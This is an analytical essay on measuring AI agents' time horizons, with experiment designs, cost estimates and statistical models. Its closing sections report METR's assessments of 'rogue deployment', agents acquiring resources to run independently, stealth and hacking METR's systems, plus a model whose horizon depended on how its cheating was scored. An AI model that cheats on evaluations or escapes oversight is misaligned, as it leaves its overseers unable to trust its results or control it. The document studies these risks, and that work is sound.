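Most published proposals would improve how horizons are measured on self-contained tasks. METR has added longer tasks because its January 2026 suite was already "nearly saturated", according to its *Progress Report December - February 2026*. Nguyen and Fithian want evaluators to publish diagnostic plots with every horizon, especially as suites add longer tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for data that would show whether the strongest baseliners took the hardest tasks.

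Other proposals concern reliability. Thomas Kwa of METR writes that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are harmful or hard to spot. He estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths. A simple calculation gives the same number. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row (0.99³⁰⁰), so a perfect score on fewer tasks wouldn't rule out a 1% failure rate. Almost all the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

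None of these proposals would measure what an agent loses when work stops and restarts. An experiment could do so directly by giving agents and people the same tasks under different conditions.

### The same work under four conditions

In the first condition, a worker does each task in a single session. In the second, the scaffold clears the agent's context window at fixed points, and the agent continues from its own notes. In the third, a different worker takes over halfway, using the files and a note from the first worker. In the fourth, a result the worker needs arrives a day after the request instead of immediately.

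The tools, instructions and final tests stay the same throughout. Each task should also include one requirement, like the warehouse's rule about order numbers, that a simulated client mentions early on and that appears in no file. Workers in all four conditions hear it at the same stage. Without such a requirement, the instructions would contain everything a successor needs, and resets would look less harmful than they are on real projects.

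The experimenter has to choose the reset points in advance, because agents normally fill their context windows more often on tasks that are going badly. Comparing attempts with and without natural resets would therefore partly compare hard tasks with easy ones. The token allowance also has to be generous, or the experiment would mostly measure the effect of the token limit.

Applying the same conditions to people is harder. Nobody works for 40 hours in one session, so people can complete the first condition only on tasks that take up to about a working day. Nobody can clear a person's memory, and the nearest equivalent is a week's break filled with other work. A person who has done a task can't repeat it as a newcomer, so each condition needs different people.

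Resets and handoffs are hard to distinguish with agents, because a copy that takes over an agent's task is in nearly the same position as an agent that has lost its context. The third condition should therefore use a different model or a person as the successor, since people and agents take over work from each other on many real projects.

Using the same tasks in every condition makes small effects much easier to see. When METR moved to new software for running its evaluations, it tested OpenAI's model o3 on both systems. Comparing the scores task by task showed that o3 had done significantly better on the old system. The difference looked like noise in the estimated horizons, which were 94 minutes on the old system (95% interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes on the new one (39 to 150).

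### A model of the costs

One equation can describe the results:

logit p = a − b·log2(t) − c·resets − d·handoffs − e·waits

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human task time in hours, and logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. The constant a is the agent's log-odds of success on a one-hour task done in one session, so it measures general ability. The log-odds fall by b with each doubling of task length, and by the last three constants with each reset, handoff and wait, respectively. For a task with no resets, handoffs or waits, the equation reduces to METR's curve, with a equal to b·log2(h) for an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours.

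In every condition, t has to be the time a person needs when working without breaks. If t included the time people spend getting back into the work, b and c would each include part of the effect of a reset.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task in one session, and each reset lowers its log-odds of success by 0.3. Five resets would lower its log-odds from 0 to −1.5 and its success rate to 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%.

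The same loss can be expressed as a shorter horizon by calculating how much shorter the task must be for the agent to return to 50% success. Each halving of the task's length adds b to the log-odds. If b is 0.565, one of the two slopes calculated earlier for GPT-5, recovering the lost 1.5 takes 1.5/0.565 ≈ 2.65 halvings, so the task must be about 2^2.65 ≈ 6.3 times shorter. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in one session would therefore have a horizon of just over six hours on work with five resets.

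That factor depends heavily on the slope. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons imply a slope b of only about 0.41, at which the same five resets would shorten its horizon by a factor of more than 12. An evaluator who reports an adjusted horizon should therefore also report the raw drop in success rate.

The equation assumes that every reset lowers the odds of success by the same proportion, but each reset might instead carry a fixed risk of losing something essential to the project. A fixed risk of about 18% per reset would also take the agent from 50% to 18% after five resets, but the two accounts differ on easier tasks. If the agent completes a task 90% of the time in one session, the equation predicts 67% after five resets, while the fixed risk predicts 33%. The experiment therefore needs some easy tasks, and some versions with one reset as well as versions with five. The equation may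 also need an extra term for combinations, because losing the context during a wait could do more harm than the separate effects of the loss and the wait combined.

Researchers need to measure all five constants separately for people. A high c makes agents worse at projects, but it makes them worse relative to people only if people lose less. Breaks may mostly make people take longer rather than fail, so the experiment has to compare working time as well as success.

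### How many tasks the experiment needs

Suppose the true success rate is 50% in one session and 30% with breaks, about what three resets would cause in the example. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

independent attempts. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The second bracket is the random variation in the two success rates, and the divisor is the square of the difference between them. Smaller differences need far more attempts. A single reset would lower success from 50% to 43%, and detecting that would take about 700 attempts per condition, so it makes sense to start with several resets per task.

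It would be tempting to get 90 attempts by running 15 tasks six times each, since six is METR's usual number of runs. But repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If its chance on the rest was even, then two-thirds of the variation in its results came from which task it got. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of attempts by

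1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between tasks. With six attempts and a share of two-thirds, the divisor is 4.3, so the 90 attempts are worth only about 21 independent ones. An evaluator would need 65 tasks with six attempts each to match 90 tasks with one attempt each, and couldn't get below 60 tasks with any number of repeats.

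Those figures assume different tasks in each condition. If the same tasks are used in both conditions and breaks only turn successes into failures, about 40 tasks would be enough. If breaks help on some tasks and hurt on others, as interruptions seem to, the number needed rises back toward 90.

### What it would cost to time people

Timing three people on each of 30 tasks that take 40 hours each would require 3,600 hours, about 1.4 times the total hours of all the baselines in METR's 2025 paper. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for machine-learning work, this would cost $540,000.

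The cost would probably be higher. Only about half of METR's baselines on its longer tasks succeeded, and METR counts only successes. If failed attempts took just as long, three successes per task would take about 7,000 hours and cost just over $1 million, and that covers only the basic timing. Running all four conditions with new people each time would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of full-time work for one person, even if everyone succeeded.

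A cheaper plan would test people under the four conditions only on eight-hour tasks, which they can do in one session. With 30 tasks and three people per condition, this would take 2,880 hours and cost $432,000. Agents could do both the eight-hour and the 40-hour tasks under every condition. If a reset reduces their performance by the same amount at both lengths, that is only a weak reason to expect the same of people, because people's memories fade over weeks and a file's contents don't.

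Thirty tasks is also slightly too few, even in the best case for paired comparisons. But human completion times, unlike the agents' results, don't become obsolete when a new model is released, so several evaluators could share the cost of collecting them and reuse the data for years. The evaluators would have to keep the tasks private so that developers couldn't train models on them.

### Alternatives to timing people

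The alternative that takes the least work is to ask experts how long a task would take. One estimate is only a little less accurate than one baseline, but experts may all tend to guess too low. An expert can easily picture the steps of a 40-hour task and forget to allow for two days spent on an approach that fails. Timing people on ten of the 30 tasks would take 1,200 hours and would show how large this error is. The evaluator could then correct the other 20 estimates.

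Records of past projects show how long work took in practice, including breaks and handoffs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR used such records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two through 82 recorded improvements. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors, and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed.

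The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A record that lists only successful improvements omits that time, so an evaluator who relied on it would greatly underestimate how long the work took. The interviews help, but people may misremember their hours. The model's results agree with the interviews, which is mildly reassuring, though METR calls the figure very uncertain.

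METR used these records to calculate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget that brings the same improvement whether it is spent on people or on an AI agent. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The Decoder reports estimates between $0 and $3,300 for six models, each of which could spend up to $10,000 per run. At $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. This measure counts partial progress, and nobody has to time a whole project to use it. But it requires a reliable numerical measure of progress, which most projects lack.

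Using real project records would also partly address Witkin's complaint that METR's results depend on a very small, biased sample of its staff's peers, because the records cover people who normally do that kind of work. This sample would be biased in another way, though, because projects that failed or dragged on are less likely to leave good records.

Field logs, such as the ones OpenAI uses, cover far more work than any experiment could, including the interruptions that occur during it. They are biased mainly because people choose which tasks to delegate, and their figures for how long the tasks would take a human are also estimates. A company could reduce the selection bias by having agents attempt a random sample of all its tasks, including ones that nobody would normally delegate.

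In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI. This prevents the bias that arises when people choose which tasks to do with AI, provided that they include all their tasks in the trial. In METR's follow-up to its 2025 trial with software developers, some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was larger than the measured one.

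Holding tasks back from a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but the trial would show no benefit if the developer kept out the five tasks that AI speeds up. METR also found that developers now run several agents at once, so it is no longer clear how much time they spend on each task. It is exploring automated analysis of agents' transcripts instead, which has the same weaknesses as field logs.

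A trial that assigned whole projects would avoid overlapping tasks, but few companies have enough similar projects. A trial with 90 one-month projects per group would take 15 years of work.

### What to report beside a horizon

A success rate leaves out much of what matters to anyone managing a project. The table compares two invented agents that each complete half of a set of 40-hour projects.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
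|---|---|---|
| Projects completed | 50% | 50% |
| Interventions per project | 12, of 10 minutes each | 6, of 25 minutes each |
| Calendar time | 9 days | 3 days |
| Milestones reached in failed projects | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Errors found more than a day late | 1 | 5 |
| Next worker's time for a standard change | 2 hours | 5 hours |

Agent B needs half as many interventions, but they take 2.5 hours of a person's time, compared with two. Kwa expects a similar pattern as horizons grow, because an AI that needs help less often will probably fail in more complex ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. Evaluators should therefore record how long interventions take as well as how many there are. They also need a fixed rule for when people may intervene, because the same agent would have a different success rate with a supervisor who only answers questions than with one who corrects every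 mistake they notice.

Calendar time is more useful if the evaluator divides it into time the agent spent working, time it had to wait, and time it could have worked but didn't. If Agent A could have worked during most of its nine days but didn't, a better timer might fix the problem. If it spent most of them waiting for a supplier, a better agent wouldn't help.

Milestones show which parts of a failed project were completed. Someone could probably finish Agent A's failed projects with little further work, unless the tenth milestone is the hard one. An evaluator can account for this by weighting each milestone by the time a person needs to complete it and marking those without which the result is useless.

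An evaluator can count late errors from the version history by comparing the date of the change that caused each fault with the date when someone found it. The evaluator should also add up the later work that someone had to redo, because an agent that makes five trivial late errors may do less damage than one that chooses the wrong database in the first hour.

The last row requires an extra experiment after the project ends. Two workers who have never seen the project make the same standard change, one to the agent's version and the other to a version built by a skilled person. If the agent's version takes much longer to change, the agent succeeded partly by leaving more work for the next worker.

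### What a horizon can rule out

Evaluators also use time horizons to judge whether an AI could carry out a dangerous project, such as a prolonged cyberattack. Suppose a model has a 16-hour horizon, and the project would take a skilled person 400 hours spread over ten weeks. With the two slopes used above, METR's curve implies a 7 to 13% chance that the model would complete the project alone if it could work continuously. Resets and waits would probably lower that chance. This is reasonable evidence that the model would usually fail on its own, provided that the project resembles METR's tasks and the curve holds for projects that long.

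It is much weaker evidence about a model working with people. They can divide the project into parts, remember what has happened, wait for deliveries and decide what to do next. The model's horizon then needs to cover only the hardest part that they can neither do themselves nor divide further. In Sumner's port of Bun, a harmless example, one engineer supplied the plan and the supervision. A group that has patience and organisation but lacks one technical skill may need only a few hours of an AI's work.

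In the equation above, people who supply the coordination remove the losses from resets, handoffs and waits, and also shorten t. An assessor therefore needs at least two estimates, one for the model alone with these losses included and one for the model with competent human help. A time horizon is of little use for estimating the second. A better test would be to give teams of people, some with the AI and some without, a harmless project of similar difficulty and compare how far they get.

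A 50% success rate may also be the wrong standard. If failures have no consequences, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, so the actual chance would be lower. But if a single failure alerts the victim or the police, even a model that succeeds half the time may be of little use to an attacker.

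Time horizons also depend on the type of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. An agent that can program for a day might therefore get stuck on a website unless a person does that part.

A long time horizon doesn't prove that an agent could run a harmful project alone. Such a project may require the agent to hide what it is doing and respond to people trying to stop it, and METR's ordinary tasks hardly test these abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*, agents in early 2026 were significantly worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents than at engineering.

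### How METR and AI developers assess risk

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 relied on the horizon more directly than METR's later work did. The two dangers it considered were an AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast and an AI that can acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. METR estimated a range of growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had equally capable models internally before release. A projection near the top of the resulting range gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours.

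METR judged that an agent with a 20-hour horizon still couldn't cause either danger. It treated the horizon as a rough upper bound on real ability, because agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. It noted that agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. It also argued that researchers can't become ten times as fast while they still check code in detail, because in some areas checking code takes more than a tenth as long as writing it would.

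The argument about checking holds as long as people check, but a company in a hurry could check less. The upper bound also applies only to agents working alone, and METR explicitly excluded misuse by people from that assessment.

This method became much harder to use in 2026, because the January suite gives unreliable results above 16 hours and so can't confirm that a model's horizon is below 20 hours. In June, METR (2026) couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 depending on how METR scored cheating. R&D World reports that excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

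METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The horizon's interval was too wide to support those conclusions on its own.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses a broader method. It covers the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and assesses whether agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR examined whether agents were able to do this, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. Its evidence on ability included six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges,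 one of which was to hack METR's own systems.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it robust against a serious effort to shut it down. It also found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check. On the MirrorCode benchmark, for example, they recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. A time horizon measured on such work is evidence of whether agents can build the tools they need, but much weaker evidence of whether they could stay hidden for weeks while a company investigates.

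The report is limited because companies could redact information and could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it. But it assessed what agents could do inside real companies, with the access and supervision they had there, and no fixed suite of tasks can assess that. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

AI developers also track the effects of AI on their own research. OpenAI publishes its models' success rates on tasks grouped by the estimated time a human would need, as one sign of whether AI is speeding up the company's research. It argues that the law should require companies to report such figures. Anthropic has set a threshold based on the speed of research instead of task length. Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Anthropic plans to monitor its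 internal AI development more closely and make its models harder to steal before it reaches that point. In August 2026 it said it didn't believe it had reached it.

METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, some staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

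A longer horizon wouldn't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Kwa writes that converting a horizon into a speed-up requires knowing how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. He suggests getting this from detailed usage logs or screen recordings. The recordings could also show how often researchers have to remind an agent of an earlier decision. Such help makes it hard to measure how well the agent can manage a project alone.
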